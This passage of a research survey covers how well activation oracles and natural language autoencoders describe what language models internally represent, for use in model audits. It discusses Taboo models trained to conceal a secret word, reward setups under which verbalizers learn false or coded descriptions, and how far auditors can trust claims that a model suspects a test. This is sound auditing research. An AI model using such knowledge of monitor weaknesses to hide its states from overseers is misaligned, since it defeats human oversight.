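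PersonaQA's facts aren't strictly privileged, because anyone can get them by asking the fine-tuned model. They stand in for facts that a model would conceal. The Taboo models are closer to that case, since they are trained never to state the secret word. Karvonen and colleagues tested 20 of them, each with its own word, on prompts that didn't contain it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

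The Taboo result is stronger evidence than the 14% on PersonaQA. The prompts are the same for all 20 models, so an oracle that used only the text and its own knowledge would answer the same way for every model. Each answer would be right for at most one model in 20, or 5%. Any accuracy above that must come from the activations.

Natural language autoencoders show the same kind of sensitivity to the target. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied a verbalizer trained on an original model, unchanged, to three Taboo versions of that model. The verbalizer gave a different answer for each version. Neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain the differences, because the text and the verbalizer were the same in all three runs.

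Karvonen and colleagues used another way to remove the influence of the text. They ran an original model and a fine-tuned copy on the same prompt, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and gave the oracle the difference between the two sets of activations. Most of what the prompt contributes should cancel out. Using the oracle's answers, an auditing agent could roughly identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. In some runs the agent could also question both models, so the results can't be attributed to the oracle alone.

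These fine-tuned models are artificial. Each has one strong, narrow change, which may be easier to detect than a belief that develops during ordinary training. Even so, the Taboo results show that verbalizers can convey information absent from the text, though not how often they do.

### Testing for text inversion and vagueness

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) introduced AObench, a set of 11 tests meant to be harder to pass by text inversion. Several concern what the target model is about to do, such as whether it will abandon its current line of reasoning or which answer it would give if interrupted.

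The most direct way to test for text inversion is to take activations from identical tokens in different contexts and check whether the oracle's answers about them differ meaningfully. Suppose "so the answer must be" appears once in a problem about ice cubes and once in a problem about hens. An oracle that recovers only those five words will give the same answer both times.

Passing this test shows that the oracle uses more than the words at that position, but it doesn't rule out text inversion altogether. The activations also contain information from earlier tokens, so an oracle could recover "ice cubes" and answer from that. The Taboo comparison is stricter because the whole text stays the same and only the target model changes.

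AObench also measures vagueness, because a general enough answer is never wrong. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the correct description of an assistant's style was that it used metaphors from art and design. Patchscopes instead produced a description of the assistant as expressing itself "in a clear, concise, and friendly manner", which is true of almost any assistant. AObench uses an LLM judge to rate whether a description is concrete and specific to the problem. On a scale adjusted for chance, the original oracles scored 0.08 and the researchers' improved oracles scored 0.21. A specific answer can still be wrong, and Bauer and colleagues warn that LLM judges of this kind are noisy.

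Much of the overall improvement came from new training questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a passage of the target's written reasoning, split it in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on that part. Replacing the LatentQA questions with these new ones raised the average AObench score from 0.24 to 0.31, and the other changes raised it to 0.44.

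It is less clear whether the improved oracles beat a reader of the text. On questions about why the target was about to change its reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's score with the full text, but only the oracle had special training. Early in the project, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same task with the preceding text in place of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They mention this only in a footnote and say they are too unsure of the result to treat it as strong evidence.

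If the result holds, oracles would be less useful for monitoring, since a model trained on text could do the same job. It wouldn't mean the activations lack the information, because a copy of the target can compute similar activations from the same text. Bauer and colleagues point out that an auditor may still want to know whether a particular activation contains something, or may be examining a model that differs from the reader.

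### Controls for the source of an answer

A *text-only baseline* should get the full text, and the same question-answering training and number of attempts as the verbalizer. The 20-token limit and the 32 attempts in Li and colleagues' experiments show how easily one side can gain an advantage. The question should also be worded neutrally. When Li and colleagues added a false hint, such as a claim that the official currency "must be" a particular one, LatentQA's accuracy fell considerably.

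A *mismatch of knowledge* between the two models can help show where the verbalizer's answers come from. A correct answer is evidence that the verbalizer read a fact from the activations if only the target has learned that fact, but it shows that the verbalizer is adding facts of its own if the target hasn't learned it. Fine-tuning or different training cut-off dates can create the mismatch. Li and colleagues also suggest collecting inputs on which the two models already disagree and checking whether the verbalizer changes its answer when it receives the target's activations.

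The input must neither contain the fact nor make it easy to guess. Shuffling removes the clue in a name, but common answers remain easy to guess, so the experiment also needs a target that never learned the fact. Using one text with several targets, as in the Taboo experiments, controls for both problems.

Repeated sampling can't replace these controls. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a Taboo word ten times and kept the answer only if at least eight samples agreed. This raised accuracy from 47% to 94%, but only 19% of cases qualified. Requiring agreement removes unstable guesses, but a verbalizer that infers "Pakistan" from a name will probably do so every time.

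In a real audit, nobody knows what the target has learned, so only some of this is possible. An auditor can still give the transcript to a text-only model and ask it the same question. Suppose a verbalizer reports that the target suspects a test, but the scenario is so contrived that the text-only model guesses the same. The report may be true, but the auditor would need other evidence that the target actually suspects one.

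## False claims in descriptions of activations

An open-ended description of an activation usually makes many claims, and some can be true while others are false. A natural language autoencoder's (NLA's) description of the carrot couplet mentioned rabbits before the model had written about them, but it also quoted a line about a white jacket that isn't in the prompt. A single grade for the whole description wouldn't show which claims were true. NLG researchers had the same problem with long machine-written texts and addressed it by grading each claim separately.

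### Checking a text claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked language models to write short biographies and measured how much of each one Wikipedia supports. Annotators first split each biography into *atomic facts*, short statements that contain one piece of information each. "Harrison was an English musician born in 1943" would become three: he was English, he was a musician, and he was born in 1943. Other annotators then looked for each fact in Wikipedia. The score is

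FActScore = number of supported facts / number of facts

averaged over the biographies. ChatGPT's biographies in 2023 contained about 35 facts each and scored 58%. Grading whole sentences would have been cruder, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

The score measures whether a chosen source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a test in which a source P supports a statement s if a reader would agree that "According to P, s". The reader first has to work out what s means in context. For example, "He was 25 years old" might mean that George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out, and a source with his date of birth and the album's release date would support that.

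The natural source for a description of an activation is the text the target model was processing. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text that ends "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". An NLA's description gives his name as Kristopher Ellis, and then as Tracy Ellzell. The table shows how the paper's scheme would treat the claim about his name and four invented claims.

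| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The text gives a performer's real name | Supported |
| His real name is Kristopher Ellis | Contradicted |
| He grew up in Ohio | Unsupported |
| A full stop comes next | Not assessed |
| The model doubts that the name is real | Not assessed |

Min and colleagues gave contradicted and unsupported facts the same label. Separating them helps when evaluating descriptions of activations, because a claim the text doesn't support may still be true of the model.

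FActScore also does not measure what a text leaves out, so a system can improve its score by writing less. An NLA could likewise improve its score by describing every passage as "a text on some topic".

### How many claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions from the Opus 4.6 NLA into claims and check each one against the text. The text supported 64% of the claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details such as quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, a theme claim might be that it concerns the Joseon dynasty, and an entity claim might be that it mentions someone called Jungjong. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. In one case, a description named a chronicle of the dynasty that the passage did not mention.

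Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens' descriptions were more often true. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim from the final token's description also appeared in the earlier tokens' descriptions. They now give repeated claims more weight when they read descriptions. This is sensible, but the repetitions aren't independent evidence. The ten activations come from nearly the same text, and one verbalizer describes them all, so it can repeat the same mistake across descriptions.

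Lek and colleagues examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They used one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as three separate judges and limited what each could see:

- The *utility judge* read only the description and answered questions about the text or the target model, such as which of ten passages came next.
- The *source-support judge* read the description and the text, and sorted the claims.
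- The *writing judge* read only the description and counted defects such as repetition, contradictions and unfinished sentences.

This keeps a fluent style from influencing the verdict on truth, or at least makes it harder.

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description they take up | Right answers about the text | Right continuation out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
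| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

More than three quarters of the claims failed in every NLA, yet the utility judge did very well with the same descriptions. This is possible because a false claim can still lead the judge to the right answer. A reader told that a passage mentions King Jungjong will pick the continuation about the Korean court, even if the passage doesn't mention him.

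Lek and colleagues therefore added a harder test with pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The judge has to identify who lent the book, using either the right text's description or the other one's. They ran this test on NLAs they had trained themselves. With no description, the judge could only guess. With the right description, its typical probability for the correct answer, converted from the reported log probabilities, was about 60% to 67% after the warm start and 68% to 82% late in training. So the descriptions contain some specific information, and more as training continues, but much less than the near-perfect scores for continuations suggest.

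Language models made all of these judgments. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that Haiku sometimes miscategorized claims, and Lek and colleagues list their reliance on automated judgments as a limitation. A strict judge could raise the failure rate by rejecting reasonable inferences, although Lek and colleagues told their judge to accept them.

### Whether training makes it worse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose. Training for better reconstruction ought to have reduced the share of false claims, because they also found that removing true claims hurt reconstruction more, on average, than removing false ones.

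Lek and colleagues report something worse. They retrained NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus v1.5 8B with Anthropic's recipe, and confabulation rose along with FVE. The correlations were 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Their measure of confabulation, however, is an index that also counts bad writing:

I = ½ · (R / R₀ + D / D₀)

R is the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted, D is the number of writing defects per description, and R₀ and D₀ are their values after the warm start. Suppose R rises from 70% to 80% and D from 0.6 to 1.4. The index rises from 1 to 1.74, but it would have reached 1.67 even if R had not changed. The real changes late in training were similar, with R up by at most 11 percentage points and D up by 0.71 to 1.00. The correlations are also less impressive than they look, since any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate.

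The disagreement with Anthropic is therefore fairly small. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that writing quality declined steadily. The two teams differ on whether the rate of false claims stayed flat or rose moderately, but they used different target models, judges and definitions of a false claim. The problem may be worse for small models, but nobody has compared small and large models with the same judge.

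Lek and colleagues also cite an experiment on initialization, which used Qwen2.5 7B and Anthropic's released code. The researchers trained two NLAs that differed only in the warm start. Claude wrote its usual guesses about what a model would be processing for the control, and statements that were related to the passage but false for the other. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that arpilleras came from Portuguese fishing villages.

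| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start almost caught up with the control on FVE, but 99.3% of its claims were still implausible, meaning untrue of the text. The share of the control's claims that were plausible fell from 21% to 7.6%. The final figure is close to the 7.4% of claims that passed in Lek and colleagues' test of the released NLA for the same model, although that test used a different judge and different instructions.

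The false descriptions used to start training still contained some truth. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and information about the last token is especially useful for reconstruction. An NLA that learned only from the final paragraph of Claude's normal guesses, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. A few true words may therefore account for most of the score of the NLA that started from false descriptions. The false claims may also have helped, because they varied with the passage in a way the reconstructor could learn.

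Another variation supports this second explanation. The researchers added the same sentence, a call for the destruction of Carthage, to each of Claude's guesses, and training removed it in fewer than 100 steps. The sentence was identical for every activation, so it used up limited space without helping the reconstructor. Training evidently removes text that carries no information about the activation, which is different from removing false text.

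### Why reconstruction can reward false text

Lek and colleagues use a toy example to explain part of the problem. Suppose an activation is an arrow of length 1 that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. Say it points right. The description "horizontal" is true and rules out half of the possibilities.

The reconstructor still has to commit to a single arrow. If it guesses "right", its squared error is 0 when the arrow points right and 4 when it points left, for an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess has errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2 for the four directions, which also average 2. The description has improved nothing. In general, the lowest achievable average error is

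2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Right and left cancel out, so μ is zero for "horizontal", as it is for no description at all. A true and informative statement earns no reward.

Extending the example shows how false descriptions can receive the full reward. Suppose the verbalizer writes "left" whenever the arrow points right and "right" whenever it points left, and the reconstructor has learned to reverse the two words. Every description is then false, but the error is 0, the best possible. A pair of models that used the words correctly would also have an error of 0, so the reward does not favor true descriptions over false ones.

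Word-overlap metrics in NLG have a similar fault, as the wrong rain forecast with the high BLEU score showed. They use overlap as a proxy for quality, much as NLAs use reconstruction as a proxy for a true description. If a researcher only reports such a score, the harm is limited to a misleading number. But NLA training also uses the score as its reward, so it changes the verbalizer in whatever way raises the score, including ways unrelated to whether the descriptions are true.

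Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depends on individual claims. He took descriptions from the released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B, changed one claim at a time to a false alternative, and computed

Δr = r(original description) − r(changed description)

where r is a reconstruction score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original descriptions scored 0.84. Of 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1% lowered the score by more than 0.05 when changed. This is a lower bound, since a similar control detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even so, if the verbalizer names the wrong king, the reconstructor will usually do about as well as with the right one.

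Some of these details may not be in the activation. Simple classifiers recovered specific facts from activations about a third as often as they recovered the gist. When a detail is missing, the verbalizer can only guess or leave it out, and the reward doesn't favor leaving it out.

Dingeto also looked for codes like the reversed "left" and "right". He trained small NLAs on artificial stories built from templates, so he knew which facts each activation could contain. All five standard runs developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. When he substituted a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims continued to affect it. The false wording was therefore a code specific to the verbalizer and the reconstructor trained with it. These were toy models, and in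 the released NLA the more common problem seems to be false details that don't affect the reconstruction.

### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, a method that gives the reconstructor the description and a copy of the activation with random noise added. The reconstructor has to remove the noise instead of producing a single best guess. If the noisy arrow lies somewhere between right and up, the word "horizontal" rules out "up" and improves the estimate, so a true but partial description is now rewarded.

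On all three models, Flow-NLA was about as useful as the standard method and made fewer bad claims. The share of bad claims fell from 83.7% to 71.9% for Qwen, from 77.8% to 60.8% for Gemma and from 81.3% to 72.8% for Apertus. This is an improvement, but most claims are still bad. The new reward also doesn't require accuracy, since descriptions that swapped "left" and "right" would help remove noise just as well. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still reward unsupported wording.

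The obvious alternative is to reward true claims directly, which Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried on Qwen3 8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They had Claude Opus 4.8 score each description from 1 to 9 for how well its claims matched the text and several sampled continuations, then added this score to the reconstruction reward.

Applying the extra reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. One source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Loyola Chicago and also mentioned a student organization at UC Berkeley. The NLA with the extra reward described a "likely university setting". That is true, but the verbalizer had become more accurate mainly by claiming less. FActScore has the same weakness, which appeared here even though the judge was instructed to give empty statements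 almost no credit.

Bazzani and Mossing then trained for 500 steps without the extra reward and 50 more with it. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, with only a small increase in vagueness. The one clear drawback was that the NLA less often mentioned concepts that the researchers had injected into the model's activations. This is probably because an injected concept isn't in the text, so the judge would count a mention of it as an error. If so, the reward discourages the reports an auditor most wants, those about things the model represents but the text doesn't contain.

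Bazzani and Mossing also found that NLAs can become less useful even as their reconstruction improves. Scores on every test they tracked improved in the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs got worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem and when a book was written, while reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that such information helps the reconstructor less than whatever replaces it.

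### Evidence in favour of the descriptions

Descriptions that contain false claims can still carry information about the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by rewriting descriptions without changing their meaning. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French each lowered FVE only slightly, and the drops didn't grow during training. Dingeto likewise found that reconstruction survived paraphrase but collapsed when he masked the content words. The reconstructor therefore seems to use roughly the same information a human reader would.

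These tests rule out a code in the phrasing of the descriptions, but not one in their content. A French translation of "the text mentions Jungjong" still mentions Jungjong. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote descriptions to be coherent, which involved removing contradictory claims, FVE fell substantially. They reasonably attribute the drop to lost information. But when two claims contradict each other, at least one is false, so some of the false claims may also have been raising FVE.

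They also compared the descriptions with the sparse-autoencoder features active on the same activations, and found strong agreement. This is useful because the features come from a method that doesn't involve a verbalizer. But the descriptions' claims were often more specific than the features. For example, a feature for Korean history would support a description's theme but have no bearing on whether it named the right king.

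Steering experiments go further, because they test whether a description has any connection to what the model does. In the couplet about the carrot, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the NLA's description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations. The researchers took the difference between them, Δ, and added it to the model's real activation h at the line break:

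h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. With a large enough α, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the second line with "rabbit", and about half the time it wrote a line such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some of the other attempts were odd, including one with a mouse in the house of a cat.

The result shows that the reconstructor can turn an edit in English into a change that affects the model's output, but it is weaker evidence that the original description was true. Whatever the two versions share, including the white jacket, largely cancels out in the subtraction, so the experiment tests only the edited words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also recognise that adding a "mouse" direction might make the model write about mice whether or not it had planned a rhyme. When they replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 did not change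 its rhyme. The same replacement did change the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan.

A second experiment avoids the repeated word. The user asks for an odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even number. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalized, and steering with the difference made odd answers much more likely. They conclude that the description captures the model's belief about its situation. Sekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice but not that it must be a belief. It could also be a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards a certain output, and the model would respond the same way in each case.

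### Claims about what the model is thinking

All the percentages above concern claims about the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their confabulation results don't cover claims about the model's thinking. Lek and colleagues exclude claims about hidden computation from their counts, and Bazzani and Mossing's judge neither rewarded nor penalized claims about the model's inner state. An NLA could therefore score perfectly on all three checks by describing every text correctly, even if it were always wrong about what the model believes or intends.

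An auditor therefore can't take 64%, or any of the other figures, as the probability that a claim like "the model suspects a test" is true. Training away the visible errors could make the auditor's job harder. Readers who notice an error like the white jacket can at least tell that the verbalizer invents things. A description without such errors would look more trustworthy even if its claims about the model were no more accurate.

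To test those claims, researchers need a fact about the model that they can establish independently. In one such test, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3 8B a series of 31 multiple-choice questions. In the first 30, a black square marked the correct option, and in the last it marked a wrong one. If Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again. If Qwen then answered correctly, the square had caused the mistake. If it gave the same wrong answer, it would have made the mistake without the square. An LLM judge had to decide which case applied, using the NLA's description of the activation at the square.

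Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used similar material, but their test was about whether the squares marked correct answers, which is a fact about the text. The new test is about what the model would have done otherwise. None of Bazzani and Mossing's improvements to the NLA clearly raised the score on this test, and neither did training beyond the first 100 steps. They think the activation may contain little information about what the model would have done, in which case no verbalizer could report it.

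### Whether an oracle knows when it is right

An activation oracle answers specific questions, so an auditor wants to know how far to trust each answer. A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared five ways of getting a confidence score, testing four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters on the secret words of the Taboo task.

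They measured *calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, where lower is better. They also measured *separation*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A separation of 0.5 means that confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Each cell gives the range over the four oracles.

| Source of the confidence score | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation |
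|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Choice from a list of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

Asking an oracle to rate its confidence with a number does not help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B wrote "100" almost every time and was right 22% of the time. The oracle for Qwen3.6 27B gave higher numbers, on average, to its wrong answers. The probabilities that the same oracles assigned to five verbal confidence labels did contain some information about their reliability. "Very high" was nearly always the most likely label, but its probability was higher when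 the answer was right.

A list of possible answers helped most. In free text, the oracles often wrote something generic such as "secret" or "password". Choosing from the list produced the right word in a third to a half of the cases where free text failed. With the list, at least 90% of the most confident half of the answers were right. An auditor looking for an unknown hidden objective has no such list, so Torrielli and colleagues recommend using agreement among samples, mainly to decide which answers to investigate first.

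Some wrong answers copied a word from the oracle's question or the target model's prompt, but the samples usually agreed less on these than on right answers. Checking for agreement is less likely to catch a mistake that an oracle makes every time, such as inferring "Pakistan" from the name Mohammad Aziz.

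## Human raters and language models as judges

Most of the percentages in the previous section come from language models' grades of the descriptions. A different model, or a person, might have graded them differently. NLG researchers usually treat human ratings as the standard for checking such grades, but human raters often disagree with one another, and even when they agree, they are sometimes judging the wrong thing.

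### Reliability and validity

Ratings are *reliable* if another rater, or the same rater on another day, would give the same ratings. They are *valid* if they measure what the researcher wants to know. Suppose three auditors read the description "the model suspects a test" and all rate its accuracy 4 out of 5 because the scenario looks contrived. Their ratings are reliable but not valid, because they measure how contrived the scenario looks rather than whether the model suspects a test.

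Simple percentages can make raters look more reliable than they are. Suppose two people each look at 100 pictures for lizards, and each finds 10. They agree on 90 of the pictures, but only five of those are pictures where both found a lizard. Researchers therefore often use *kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P₀ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P₀ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave as many yeses as they actually did, but at random. Here Pₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82, so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to larger groups of raters.

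Unreliable ratings also limit how well any metric can correlate with them. If people's ratings correlate at only 0.5 with their own ratings a week later, even a perfect measure of what they were trying to rate would correlate with their ratings at no more than √0.5, or about 0.71. A metric's weak correlation with human judgment may therefore be partly due to unreliable ratings.

### What NLG raters were rating

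In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) examined 165 papers with human evaluations, published at two NLG conferences between 2000 and 2019. The papers contained 478 evaluations of individual qualities, and used 204 different names for those qualities. The researchers grouped the evaluations by what each seemed to measure and found 71 distinct criteria.

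Papers often used the same name for different criteria. "Fluency" had 15 meanings and "readability" had ten. "Fluency" could mean grammar, readability, resemblance to human writing, or the overall quality of wording and content. If one system scores 4.2 for fluency in one paper and another scores 3.8 in a second paper, the difference may come from the question the raters answered. Readers often couldn't tell which meaning a paper intended, because just over half of the papers defined none of their criteria.

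Howcroft and colleagues also found 50 questions that combined several criteria, such as "how grammatical and readable is this text?" A rater who finds a text grammatical but hard to read has to decide which quality matters more, and raters will decide differently.

The figure of 71 depends on human judgment. When nine of the researchers independently annotated ten other papers, their alpha was only 0.12 for which criterion each evaluation measured and 0.52 for the type of data collected. They attribute part of the disagreement to unclear papers, and they revised their instructions once more before the final count. Another team might well have reached a different number, but the low agreement also supports their main point, since nine specialists couldn't agree on what many of these evaluations had measured.

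Raters' instructions had similar problems. Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024), in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, collected 227 sets of instructions from papers at three large conferences and found defects in 77% of them. The most common were ambiguous definitions and rating scales with unexplained points. One set, for raters choosing the better of two image captions, included the line "a better caption is your subjective judgement". Researchers had chosen to publish these instructions, so unpublished ones may be worse.

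A rating of one quality also can't replace a rating of another. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) cites an analysis of summaries in which ratings of language quality barely correlated with ratings of how well the summary covered the source. Decent language was necessary for a high coverage rating but not sufficient. If the same holds for activation descriptions, a high clarity rating is only weak evidence of accuracy.

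Many researchers also judge texts informally. *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (Zhou, Daumé and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 61 NLG practitioners, 77% of whom said they always or often examined generated texts by hand. Of those, only 38% usually followed a formal method. One interviewee described "reading a lot of samples" and choosing the system that seemed better overall. An interpretability researcher who reads some descriptions and reports that they look reasonable is doing much the same. Reading samples is a good way to notice problems, but it can't show how common they are unless the researcher decides beforehand which samples to read and what counts as a problem.

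Reiter (2026) warns in *NLG Evaluation* that crowdworkers may cheat by having a language model do the rating, but he gives no estimate of how often this happens. Measuring agreement between raters might not reveal the cheating, because crowdworkers who used the same chatbot would probably agree more than people do. Such cheating would also undermine any attempt to check an LLM judge against human raters, since some of the supposedly human ratings would come from language models.

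Reiter reports a shift towards having experts mark specific problems in a text instead of rating it on a scale. Checking a description claim by claim, as in FActScore, is similar. This helps with reliability because two people are more likely to agree on whether a passage mentions King Jungjong than on whether a description deserves a 3 or a 4.

### Human ratings of unit labels

Crowdworkers have rated unit labels for years, mostly for image models. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) that raters usually judge a label only against the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. This measures only recall, so raters could all agree that "animal" suits a neuron that responds only to pets.

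Researchers studying SAE features have often served as their own raters. Paulo and Belrose, for example, did the human part of their odd-one-out test themselves. Researchers understand the task and take care over it, but they also know which result they want. They can reduce this bias by hiding the automatic scores from the raters, as *From Input to Output* did, or by hiding which method produced each label.

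A revised version of the crowdsourcing paper, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), changes the raters' task. They see a label and 15 images and select the images that show what the label describes. They don't see the neuron's activations or give an opinion on the label. The researchers then correlate the neuron's activation on each image with whether the label fits that image. The new task makes it much harder for a label to score well just by sounding sensible. It also lets the researchers measure the raters' errors, because some images already have trusted labels.

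Human checking is expensive at this scale. At $0.004 per judgment, having three people check one label against 50,000 images costs $600. Checking a random sample costs less but is often uninformative. If a label fits 50 of the 50,000 images, a random sample of 180 will contain none of those 50 about 84% of the time.

The researchers therefore choose images that are likely to matter. A cheap image model called SigLIP estimates how well the label fits each image. An image is more likely to be chosen if both this estimate and the neuron's activation are far from average. The probability of choosing image x is

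q(x) = 0.8 · s(x) + 0.2 · p(x)

where s(x) is the probability based on SigLIP and the activation, and p(x) is the probability under purely random choice. Each chosen image then counts in proportion to p(x)/q(x), so an image ten times as likely to be chosen as under random choice counts one-tenth as much. This keeps the sample from favouring labels that suit the chosen images. The random part ensures that every image has some chance of being chosen, including those SigLIP gets wrong. In the researchers' tests, this method needed about 13 times fewer images than random sampling for the same accuracy.

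Rater error was the other problem. In a trial with 10 neurons, crowdworkers' answers differed from the images' existing labels about 23% of the time. When a concept is rare, errors at this rate produce more wrong selections than correct ones. If 10 of 1,000 images show a lizard, a rater with a 23% error rate will select about 8 of the lizard images and about 228 others.

A majority vote doesn't solve this. Suppose that before anyone looks, the chance that an image shows a lizard is 5%, and two of three raters then say that it does. If each rater is wrong 23% of the time, the chance of a lizard is

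(0.77² · 0.23 · 0.05) / (0.77² · 0.23 · 0.05 + 0.23² · 0.77 · 0.95) ≈ 0.15

If two of the three raters say yes, a majority vote would count the image as a lizard, although the chance that it shows one is only 15%. Even if all three say yes, the chance is 66%. *Beyond Top Activations* uses these probabilities instead of votes, which cuts the number of ratings needed by about a factor of three. In its main analysis, SigLIP's estimate for the image replaces the fixed 5% prior. The calculation assumes that raters' mistakes are independent, which would be false if several of them used the same chatbot.

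Together, the two techniques cut the cost by a factor of about 40. The full study evaluated labels from five methods for 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. Three people judged each of 180 images per label, which cost $2.16 per label and $2,160 in total, compared with about $90,000 for random sampling and majority votes.

Linear Explanations, the only one of the five methods designed to fit a neuron's whole range of activations, did best, but its average correlation was only about 0.2. Two newer methods that use language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers think this is partly because the newer methods focus on the strongest activations and so produce overly specific labels. Those labels might have done well in the usual design, where raters see only the strongest activations. However, the study covered neurons in image models, and SAE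 features may be easier to label.

Agreement among the crowdworkers was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B-16. In the trial it was 0.40, while three of the researchers reached 0.77 on the same 10 neurons, so careful raters can evidently do much better than typical crowdworkers. The labels also mattered, since the trial used clear ones, whereas the full study included some, like "Undetermined Selectivity", that no rater could apply to a picture. Low agreement can thus be a sign of a bad label, which an auditor would miss if the ratings were simply averaged.

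### Language models as judges

LLM judges are cheap and don't get tired, and their use has spread quickly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 NLG papers published at four conferences from 2020 to 2025. Fewer than 1% of the papers published before 2023 used LLM judges, compared with 46% of those published in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period and is now less common than LLM judging.

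Yang and colleagues found that papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely to include a human evaluation as papers without one, after adjusting for year, task and conference. LLM judges therefore haven't simply replaced people, but many papers that use both never compare them. In all, 254 papers explicitly checked their LLM judge against people, and whether that is a small share depends on which papers one includes in the total.

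| Papers from 2020 to 2025 | Number | Share that checked an LLM judge against people |
|---|---|---|
| All NLG papers | 3,334 | 7.6% |
| Papers with an LLM judge | 679 | 37.4% |
| Papers with an LLM judge and human evaluation | 433 | 58.7% |

The most relevant figure is 37.4%. The 7.6% figure exaggerates the problem because most of these papers had no LLM judge to check. Yang and colleagues also report that 16% of papers in 2025 made the comparison. If that means 16% of all papers that year, then about 35% of those with an LLM judge made it, so the practice wasn't becoming much more common.

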